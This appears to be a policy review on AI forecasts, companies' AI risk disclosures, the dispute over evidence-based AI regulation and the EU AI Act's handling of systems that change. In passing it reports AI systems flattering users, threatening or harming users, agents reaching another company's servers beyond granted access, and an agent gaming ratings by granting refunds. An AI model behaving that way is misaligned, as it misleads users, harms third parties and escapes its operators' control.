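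The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

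Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The experts also had to predict whether most of the panel would one day agree that AGI existed, so their answers reflect expectations about people as well as machines. The Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the panel's first results, after readers pointed out that it had misinterpreted the answers to a question of this type.

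*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is almost at the other extreme. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. This is narrower than the Institute's AGI, but the difference in definitions cannot easily explain a gap of more than 20 years between the forecasts, because they expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Even they called the recent acceleration "very unexpected". The forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had previously given only a 50 per cent chance of such a researcher arriving before 2029.

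Some of the Institute's shorter-term forecasts went out of date during the survey. Experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Anthropic's staff can see models that the company has not released, so they might know better than outsiders what is coming. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their views with those of American adults. Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work, while 5 per cent of American workers thought so about their own jobs.

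The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups held similar views of what AI could already do but differed in how much it helped them. Among adults who used AI at work, 26 per cent said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic staff.

The staff may be right because they have seen more, or they may be generalising from programming, which AI does unusually well. They also work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress. Nobody can score their answers before 2030, but given the record of the past 18 months, it would be unwise to dismiss them as hype.

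### From capability to harm

None of this measures how well anyone foresaw harm. A test score measures what a model can do, but the amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, what they use it for, how often it fails and what protects the people affected. Even perfect forecasts of FrontierMath scores would not have helped anyone foresee the harm done by the flattering version of GPT-4o, which did not depend on any advance in mathematics.

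AI's capabilities and their effects can also advance at different speeds. Todd notes that most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Forecasters could therefore be roughly right about the economy even if they were badly wrong about the technology. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff and the public linked AI's capabilities to the economy in much the same way. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, though both groups could be wrong about that link.

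The Institute did ask about harm in its next survey, in May and June, when its panel estimated the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts and superforecasters most often expected cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure to cause such an event.

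The panel also compared a world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 with one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The experts expected reported losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 in the slower world and $70 billion in the faster one. They therefore expected losses to more than double even with slow progress, and to be only about 50% higher in the faster world than in the slower one, despite its far more capable AI.

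Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a particular condition is or isn't met, are hard to score because only one of the two cases can occur, and forecasts for the other can never be checked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which could make it much cheaper to keep a large record of predictions. Researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters do on conditional questions.

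An event can also resemble a forecast without meeting its terms. The experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic had already released both models, so the order did not resolve the forecast.

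### What companies told investors

Companies know more about their own products than a panel does, and those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are legally required to disclose their material risks. These are risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep a company's shares. The proportion of companies in the S&P 500 share index that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025.

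In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm that their AI systems went on to cause. They took 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had a suitable filing both before and after the incident.

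AI models then sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. On 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a person's, at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An incident counted as disclosed beforehand if the company's latest annual report, or a quarterly report since then, mentioned that type of AI risk. The researchers also checked the next regular filing and any special announcement of the incident.

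| Type of risk in filings before the incident | Type of risk in filings afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

In 55 per cent of cases, companies had told investors nothing about that type of AI risk before the incident, and in 50 per cent they still said nothing about it in their next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

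Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, show how incidents are matched with company filings. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned of in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet did not warn of harm to the supply of news and information in its filings before or after that incident.

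Across the whole study, companies disclosed the type of risk, either before or after the incident, for 67 per cent of system failures (product errors, breakdowns and attacks). They did so for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. The gap also appears within single companies. Microsoft had previously disclosed the type of risk for 60 per cent of its system failures and for none of its harms to society.

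The figure of one half depends on how strictly one reads the filings. The researchers accepted very general sentences as disclosure. They counted Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up. In a sample of 94 matches, nearly half rested on general statements like this. A stricter reading would raise the share of incidents counted as undisclosed, but accepting any mention of any AI harm would lower it to 26 per cent.

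Companies have also begun to disclose much more. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies disclosed neither before nor after the incident fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but disclosure of harms to society barely improved.

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Five companies account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents. Private companies are absent, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. AI models did most of the sorting and may have misread some passages. The researchers saw only what companies disclosed, not what each incident cost them.

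### Why a company might leave a risk out

That last gap matters most for judging foresight. When a filing omits a risk, readers can't tell whether nobody at the company thought of it or whether its managers and lawyers knew about it but doubted that it would cost shareholders much.

Allmendinger and colleagues think the second explanation fits better, and several of their findings support this. Disclosure was more common for discrimination and privacy, where victims can complain or sue, than for harms spread across a whole society. Criminals are well known to use AI for scams, yet 42 per cent of fraud incidents involved a company that had not disclosed the risk. In most of these cases someone else had misused the system, as with deepfake advertisements on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk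 before only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly because even a serious injury to a warehouse worker costs the company little relative to its revenue.

The timing of disclosures supports the same conclusion. In August 2018 Microsoft's annual report warned of flawed algorithms, biased data, poor predictions, and controversy over AI's effects on privacy and employment. At the end of 2022, still no more than 5 per cent of companies disclosed any one of these five types of risk. The share disclosing any AI harm then rose from 13 per cent to 46 per cent in two years. The risk of biased data was already known, but ChatGPT had come out and investors had started to care. Some companies may have used little AI before then, and so had good reason not to mention it.

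The evidence is weaker for harms to society, because hardly any company ever disclosed them. Alphabet may have known that a change to its search engine could ruin a small newspaper and thought the loss immaterial, or nobody there may have considered it. Internal documents could settle this, as they did for the tobacco companies.

A disclosure is also poor evidence of foresight. Lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of, and an earlier study found that after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed cybersecurity risks whether or not they were especially exposed to them. If AI companies do the same, the share of undisclosed incidents will keep falling without anyone getting better at predicting harm. Only 6 per cent of companies' first disclosures of a type of AI risk came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

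### Harms foreseen in kind

One could argue that people foresaw most AI harms well enough, whatever companies told their shareholders. Three months after Microsoft warned about biased data, a researcher found that its face-analysis software read more negative emotions into photographs of Black basketball players than of white ones. In February 2016, Tesla disclosed the risk that drivers would rely too much on its driver-assistance features, and it had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 per cent of its incidents.

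In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which described 21 risks in six groups. They expected language models to reproduce discrimination, leak private information, give false medical or legal advice, help criminals with fraud and damage some people's jobs. They also warned that people who came to see a chatbot as human might rely on it too much or use it unsafely.

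Much of this has happened. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI involve people who trusted a chatbot with their most serious problems, much like a risk on the 2021 list. The list's main omissions arose because it dealt with models that produce text. It left out the fake nudes that make up so much of the recorded harm to children, and it did not describe hundreds of agents organising an attack on another company.

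This good record counts against any claim that the harms of language models came as a complete surprise. But the list gave no dates or rates, so it could hardly be wrong, and it would not have helped a regulator in 2021 decide whether to worry more about fraud or about dependence on chatbots. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-assisted scams and similar crimes are still limited, even though people have expected these crimes for years. For these harms, the missing knowledge is mostly quantitative, and better measurement could supply it.

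These methods are badly suited to finding harms that nobody has imagined. A panel answers only the questions that somebody thought to write. Allmendinger and colleagues had to fit each incident into one of 24 existing types, so they would have put a new kind of harm in the nearest one. The Institute's question about an event that kills 50 people is better because it covers any kind of disaster, including one that no panelist had thought of. It still would not cover a harm that built up slowly among millions of users.

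## The dispute over acting before the evidence is in

Governments must decide what to do about harms that people can name but cannot yet measure. They can restrict AI until its makers show it is safe, or delay far-reaching rules until the evidence improves. They can also prepare society to cope with whatever goes wrong, or make companies produce the missing evidence. Several leading participants in the dispute support more than one of these policies.

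Much of the argument grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from people who doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks.

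### Precaution

The precautionary principle requires a technology's promoters to show that it is safe, rather than its critics to show that it is dangerous. American state officials seldom take this view of AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy reports, found that the reports treated AI as unavoidable and hardly discussed slowing or refusing its adoption.

One way to apply the principle is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets the regulator's standards. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains that the reasoning behind this and similar proposals is that developers should bear the burden of proof because they know more about their models than regulators do. The paper's main mathematical result is that such schemes can achieve what the regulator wants for some kinds of rule but not others.

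Another reason for precaution, according to the journalist Derek Thompson, is that AI develops abilities that even its makers don't know about. He thinks this justifies a government in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

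They object that such restrictions fall on companies and ordinary users instead of the criminals who misuse a product, and that the restrictions are hard to maintain. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is difficult to get, but AI has no similar bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation might have to license new models, then ban open-weight ones, and eventually control what researchers publish. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these controls, and online banking now relies on encryption.

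Holding back a technology can also lead to deaths. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), an opinion article, criticises Congress for failing to pass two bills that would have helped driverless cars to spread, and points to more than 278,000 traffic deaths between 2018 and 2024. That is the total for all American roads, so it greatly overstates how many deaths the bills could have prevented. If driverless cars had done 1 per cent of the driving and caused 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers over the same distance, they would have prevented about 2,200 deaths, which is still a serious number.

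Supporters of precaution can reply that some damage is permanent, so a government that waits for proof will act too late to prevent it. Scientists predicted that CFCs would harm the ozone layer before anyone had detected the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right. They ask for a stronger justification when a government acts on a harm that has not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also agree that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. If a restriction gains only a few months, its value depends on how well people use that time.

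### Waiting for stronger evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that governments pursuing "highly committal policy" should hold the evidence of the risks to "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks it addressed.

They suggested that governments act in the meantime through a registry of capable models, reports of harm after release and more disclosure by developers. They also wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint matching possible findings, such as a particular ability or a demonstrated harm, to possible responses. People who disagree about whether a danger is coming could still agree on what to do if it arrived.

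Much of this argument depends on marginal risk, the additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technologies such as search engines. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner instructions he could easily have found online, its marginal risk is close to zero. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to their existing rules for computer systems until they understand AI's marginal risks. He recalled that many people had called OpenAI's early GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and that others had expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 presidential election. He saw little sign that either fear had come true.

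Casado uses "marginal risk" more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues do. He means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change of policy, as internet worms did. If AI doubled the losses from ordinary fraud, Bommasani and colleagues would count the increase as a marginal risk, but Casado might not, because fraud is not a new class of risk. Two people who ask for evidence of marginal risk can therefore disagree about whether they already have it.

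In *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, responds to the claim that governments regulated social media too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. ITIF argues that legislators could hardly have chosen well 20 years ago, because people still disagree about whether platforms should remove more posts or fewer. Congress has tried for years to pass a national privacy law, but its members cannot agree on the details. Rules can also do harm, as when measures against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger.

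Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado (2026), all of Andreessen Horowitz, argued on a podcast that uncertainty about future rules deters companies from releasing open models and favours large, established companies over start-ups.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology governance, object that waiting is also a decision, because the technology keeps changing society in the meantime. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), they accept that early regulators may worry about the wrong thing. When steam trains were new, authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. But a government can change a rule as it learns more, so it does not have to get everything right the first time.

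ITIF could reply that governments seldom change their rules, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision. Casado's examples are less persuasive now than when he wrote in December 2024. GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, but OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, and nine states have sued the company over harm to users. Governments that adopt his standard need to say in advance what evidence would meet it, since otherwise they can always ask for more.

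### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders to guard against biological attacks, and help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems before attackers do. Both measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

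Many of the policies they recommend are "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. These include early warning systems, duties to report harm, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They are more cautious about encouraging open-weight models, which would spread the means of defence more widely if AI is a normal technology but could make a future superintelligent system harder to control.

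Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is computer security. For years, free software tools have found flaws in programs on a scale no human could match, and defenders now use these tools routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

Critics doubt that the past is a good guide. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that would not mean AI resembles older technologies, although the writer thinks the policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. An incident in July 2026 also weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents reached another company's servers from inside a test, and nobody had chosen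 to give them that access. The attack was far from the catastrophe the two were discussing, but it shows that people do not always control when a system begins to affect the outside world.

Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that better-defended servers would have stopped the agents just as they would stop human intruders. The more serious difficulty is that resilience requires many institutions to do their jobs well, and they describe the US government's record on this as underwhelming. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and agencies would have to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. The case for resilience is therefore weaker where the government cannot carry it out.

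People who expect much faster change sometimes recommend similar preparations. *Radical Optionality* assumes a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, it recommends building governments' capacity now so they can respond to a wide range of outcomes. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

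### How a demand for proof can prevent evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to publish. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

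Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler differences in how it describes groups are harder to detect. Most AI researchers come from a few countries, so they may test for the kinds of unfairness that Western societies discuss and overlook others, such as caste discrimination in India. In one study, the values researchers stated in 100 influential machine-learning papers were overwhelmingly about performance, and few were about ethics or users' rights.

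Experience can also be falsely reassuring. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, nine successes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28 per cent on each flight.

Most of these biases would make AI look safer than it is, but some would make it look more dangerous. News reports favour dramatic failures, and the researchers who studied misevolution chose situations likely to expose a weakness. Casper and colleagues give good reasons to distrust the overall picture, but they do not show how wrong it is.

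Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce knowledge. If a government refuses to require disclosure until it has proof of harm, it may never get the information needed to prove it.

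They propose 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while the United Kingdom and the US federal government had adopted one each.

Mandatory records could also change what companies write down. Lawyers often advise companies not to document dangers, because an engineer's email about a possible fault may later help someone who sues. Casper and colleagues would require every developer to keep records and let courts compare each company's records with its competitors', so a company could no longer protect itself by leaving dangers undocumented.

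The California report by Bommasani and colleagues (2025) takes a similar view. It recommends public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harm after release. It also counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, because nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The example slightly overstates the case, since physicists could rely on a well-tested theory and AI researchers have nothing comparable. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both this report and the 2024 article that argued for a high standard of evidence. The two positions are compatible because the article applied that standard only to far-reaching rules.

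In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) supports registering autonomous agents as well as advanced models. She points out that most work on AI governance is about what the rules should be, but that governments also need institutions that can make and apply them.

Some critics object that process rules burden developers and may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what these rules require, and that any stricter rules would come from people persuaded by the evidence. They call the burden of some misdirected paperwork "practically negligible". This is more plausible for a registration form than for an independent audit, which takes skilled people weeks of work.

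A more troubling objection is that reporting duties may not produce reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds important limits in the EU's duty to report and warns that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose. Careful drafting could close some of these gaps, but reports cannot undo irreversible harm, and process rules alone would not prevent it.

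### Do motives settle the question?

Casper and colleagues also question why some people ask for more evidence. They found that five of the 2024 article's 17 writers had industry ties that were not disclosed in it. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the writers added a note acknowledging that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not give details.

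Readers should have had this information. An undisclosed interest is a good reason to doubt a claim that others cannot check, such as a company's description of its own safety tests. But anyone can examine the argument that a badly understood problem leads to bad laws, and its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. Casado was open about his interest. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said, according to Fortune (2024), adding that he hoped academics and technologists would be the ones to inform policymakers.

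People can also question the motives of those who warn about AI's dangers. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes a cynical theory that some AI executives emphasise danger to make regulators depend on their companies for guidance. If a suspect motive were enough to refute the case for waiting, it would also refute those executives' warnings.

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the origin of three calls for more evidence, which came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of action on climate change in 1990, and members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024. The statements sound alike, though an honest sceptic would use much the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp.

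Their charge about motives therefore does not rebut the case for waiting. Their argument about process rules rebuts part of it, whether or not the sceptic is honest, but leaves the case for a high standard of evidence largely intact when a government is considering a ban or a licensing system.

### What evidence reaches American regulators

When a US agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite and consider written comments from the public. Companies might use their greater knowledge to overwhelm the agency with technical material, a danger researchers call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments, each at least two pages long, on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

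Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a civil society organisation about nine and a university nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited research about as often as businesses did, but cited legal sources more than three times as often.

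Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but found no reliable difference between groups. More than half of the organisations cited themselves at least once. Just 38 of them, including universities, campaign groups and companies, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. The measure may miss some self-citation by businesses because they mostly cite websites, whose authorship is recorded less completely than that of research articles.

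About 42 per cent of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. The share did not differ reliably between groups. Preprints are free to read and appear months before the final article, so a regulator who ignored them would have to rely on older evidence.

The results are evidence against the idea that companies submit large amounts of research through this channel. Tran and colleagues go further, writing that businesses' low citation rate conflicts with the AI industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and that these calls may be a way to delay regulation. Their data cannot establish this, because the business category includes companies of every kind and the researchers did not record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule, or which companies had called for evidence elsewhere.

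They also could not tell what was on the cited websites, some of which may have hosted detailed technical reports. They left out supplementary attachments, and a count of public comments does not capture private meetings or lobbying. Nor does the study test Casper and colleagues' main concern, since a university may cite papers that a technology company paid for, and research that was never done cannot be cited.

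### A worked example

A calculation shows why reasonable people can reach different conclusions. Suppose a suspected harm has a 20 per cent chance of being real and would do 100 units of damage if uncontrolled. A government could adopt a rule now that costs 10 and prevents all the damage. If it waits, it pays nothing unless the harm turns out to be real, in which case it pays 15 for late control and a share *f* of the damage has already happened.

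The expected cost of a policy is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. For waiting, it is:

0.2 × (15 + 100*f*) = 3 + 20*f*

The early rule costs 10 whether or not the harm is real. Waiting is therefore cheaper when the government can gain control before 35 per cent of the damage is done (*f* < 0.35).

This assumes that the early rule addresses the right problem. If it does so only half the time, the government always pays 10 for the rule and half the time also pays the full expected cost of waiting. Waiting is then cheaper unless *f* is above 0.85.

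The government could instead require companies to report signs of harm. Suppose this costs 2 and lets officials act when only a fifth of the damage has happened.

| Policy | Expected cost | If *f* would otherwise be 0.2 | If *f* would otherwise be 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 + 20*f* | 7 | 15 |
| Early rule, certain to be well aimed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early rule, well aimed half the time | 11.5 + 10*f* | 13.5 | 17.5 |
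| Reporting duty that brings *f* to 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The reporting duty is the best policy when people would otherwise recognise the harm late. If they would recognise it early anyway, waiting is best because the duty wastes 2 units. In general, the duty is worthwhile if it reduces *f* by more than 0.1.

The result changes for a much larger harm. If the damage were 10,000 instead of 100, the well-aimed early rule would have a lower expected cost than waiting whenever *f* was above 0.0035. The reporting duty would have an expected cost of 405, compared with 10 for the rule, because it would still allow a fifth of the damage.

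Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation as a basis for AI policy, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to work out the odds. The example supports their objection. With *f* at 0.6, the reporting duty is the cheapest policy if the chance of harm is 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, the well-aimed early rule would be cheapest, costing 10 compared with 10.75 for the duty and 18.75 for waiting. Few people could justify choosing one of those probabilities over the other. The calculation is still useful for finding out what people disagree about, even if nobody should use it to choose a law.

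### Facts in dispute

One disagreement is about how much of the harm from AI people can reverse. Supporters of precaution tend to think of events that can't be reversed, such as deaths or the release of a dangerous open-weight model, while supporters of waiting for evidence more often discuss faults that companies can repair.

People also disagree about how well legislators can target rules. ITIF thinks they will often get the target wrong, and Bommasani and colleagues share that worry about major laws. Casper and colleagues think process rules need less precision, since a duty to report serious incidents can reveal a harm that legislators never thought of. But the duty can reveal a harm only if it produces something a company would recognise as an incident, which growing dependence on a companion app might not.

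How quickly people recognise harm matters just as much. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but regulators often took years to act on the dangers of new drugs. No single value of *f* fits AI as a whole. A government could reasonably wait to see whether a new model is irritating to use, require long-term monitoring of its effects on mental health, and insist on pre-release safeguards against its use in developing biological weapons.

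The example also leaves out who bears the losses. A company bears much of the cost of a rule, while the damage may fall on people who never used its product. Also missing are the benefits a restriction might destroy, the harm a badly aimed rule might do, and the effect of one country's rules on developers elsewhere. The example treats the policies as alternatives, but a government could combine them, for example by requiring reports now and agreeing in advance on the evidence that would justify a restriction.

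### Values in dispute

Better measurement would not end the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no way to quantify the harm of breaking that principle. Someone more concerned about the potential victims may think it worse for a state to leave them unprotected because experts disagree.

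People also disagree about how much worse a catastrophe is than many smaller harms. Some consider human extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent every future life, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else when harms are weighted by their probability. Others would prioritise the fraud, discrimination and job losses that people may suffer in the meantime. ITIF's questions about social media, such as whether more privacy is worth a subscription fee, are also partly about values, so studies alone could not answer them.

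Someone who fears a bad rule more than a missing one might still accept an early rule that was easy to correct. Suppose, in the example, that an early rule was badly aimed, but officials noticed and replaced it when only a fifth of the damage had happened. With *f* otherwise at 0.6, its expected cost would fall from 17.5 to 13.5, which is less than the cost of waiting. That depends on whether the law lets officials change a rule soon after they find it is wrong.

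## Legal tools for systems that keep changing

Even a rule that targets the right problem can become outdated when the product changes. Product safety law is mostly written for products that stay the same. A manufacturer shows that a toaster is safe, gets permission to sell it and then makes thousands more to the same design. But within weeks of going on sale, an AI system can differ from the version its developer tested.

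*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a certified system that sorts a hospital's emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the developer had planned for. For about a month, the developer retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. The developer also adds constraints to make the system fairer across age groups and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the developer does not oversee. Accuracy stays steady, and the developer insists that the system is still the same. Many doctors think it has become a different system and needs a full, expensive reassessment.

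The certificate still describes the system as it was before the outbreak. But a law banning all changes might have been worse for the patients, because the original model was trained on data from people unlike those now arriving.

### When an altered system counts as a new one

The EU's AI Act deals with systems that change after release through the concept of a "substantial modification". Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems used in areas such as policing, education and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

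A change made after the system goes on sale or into use is a substantial modification if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The altered system is then legally new and needs a new assessment.

The purpose of the hospital's system stayed the same, so the answer depends on whether unplanned changes affected compliance. Under Ferrario's own test, a system remains the same if it keeps its function and the commitments about how it should work, and meets those commitments to the same degree. He concludes that the fairness constraints and new explanations altered the commitments, so the hospital's system became a new one unless the developer had planned for the changes. Applied strictly, his test would also treat a system as new if it had only become more accurate, so a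 regulator would need to allow some margin.

The Act's wording is also ambiguous. Under Article 3, a change matters if compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to changes that "may affect" it. A developer relying on the article could wait for evidence of a problem before reassessing the system, even though the recital would require reassessment on suspicion.

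Agents that learn during use are harder to fit into this scheme because nobody decides to change them. No engineer altered the customer-service agent that learned to earn high ratings by granting refunds. Its developer might have stated in the assessment that the agent would learn from experience, without foreseeing this result. The exemption for planned changes covers only those the developer determined and assessed in advance, so it should not cover this change, but somebody has to notice the change first.

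Intended purpose is also a weak guide to general-purpose AI, since users and deployers choose most of its uses. To address this, the Act gives the developer's duties to deployers who substantially modify another company's system or repurpose it for a high-risk use, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A company that instructs an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore have to assess a model it knows far less about than the developer does. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) includes a similar case, in which someone uses a general-purpose system in a high-risk field and turns it into an agent.

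Regulators also need to know when two copies count as the same system. In Ferrario's example, the developer has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If patients at one come to harm, the authorities have to decide whether the other eleven, which may have altered their copies, must make the same repair. He finds no test for this in the Act. EU medical device law has one, which lets a manufacturer rely on another device's clinical data if the two are similar enough technically, biologically and clinically. Without such a test for AI, investigators will find it harder to combine cases from different places as doctors did with asbestos, and may recognise a harm later.

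### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

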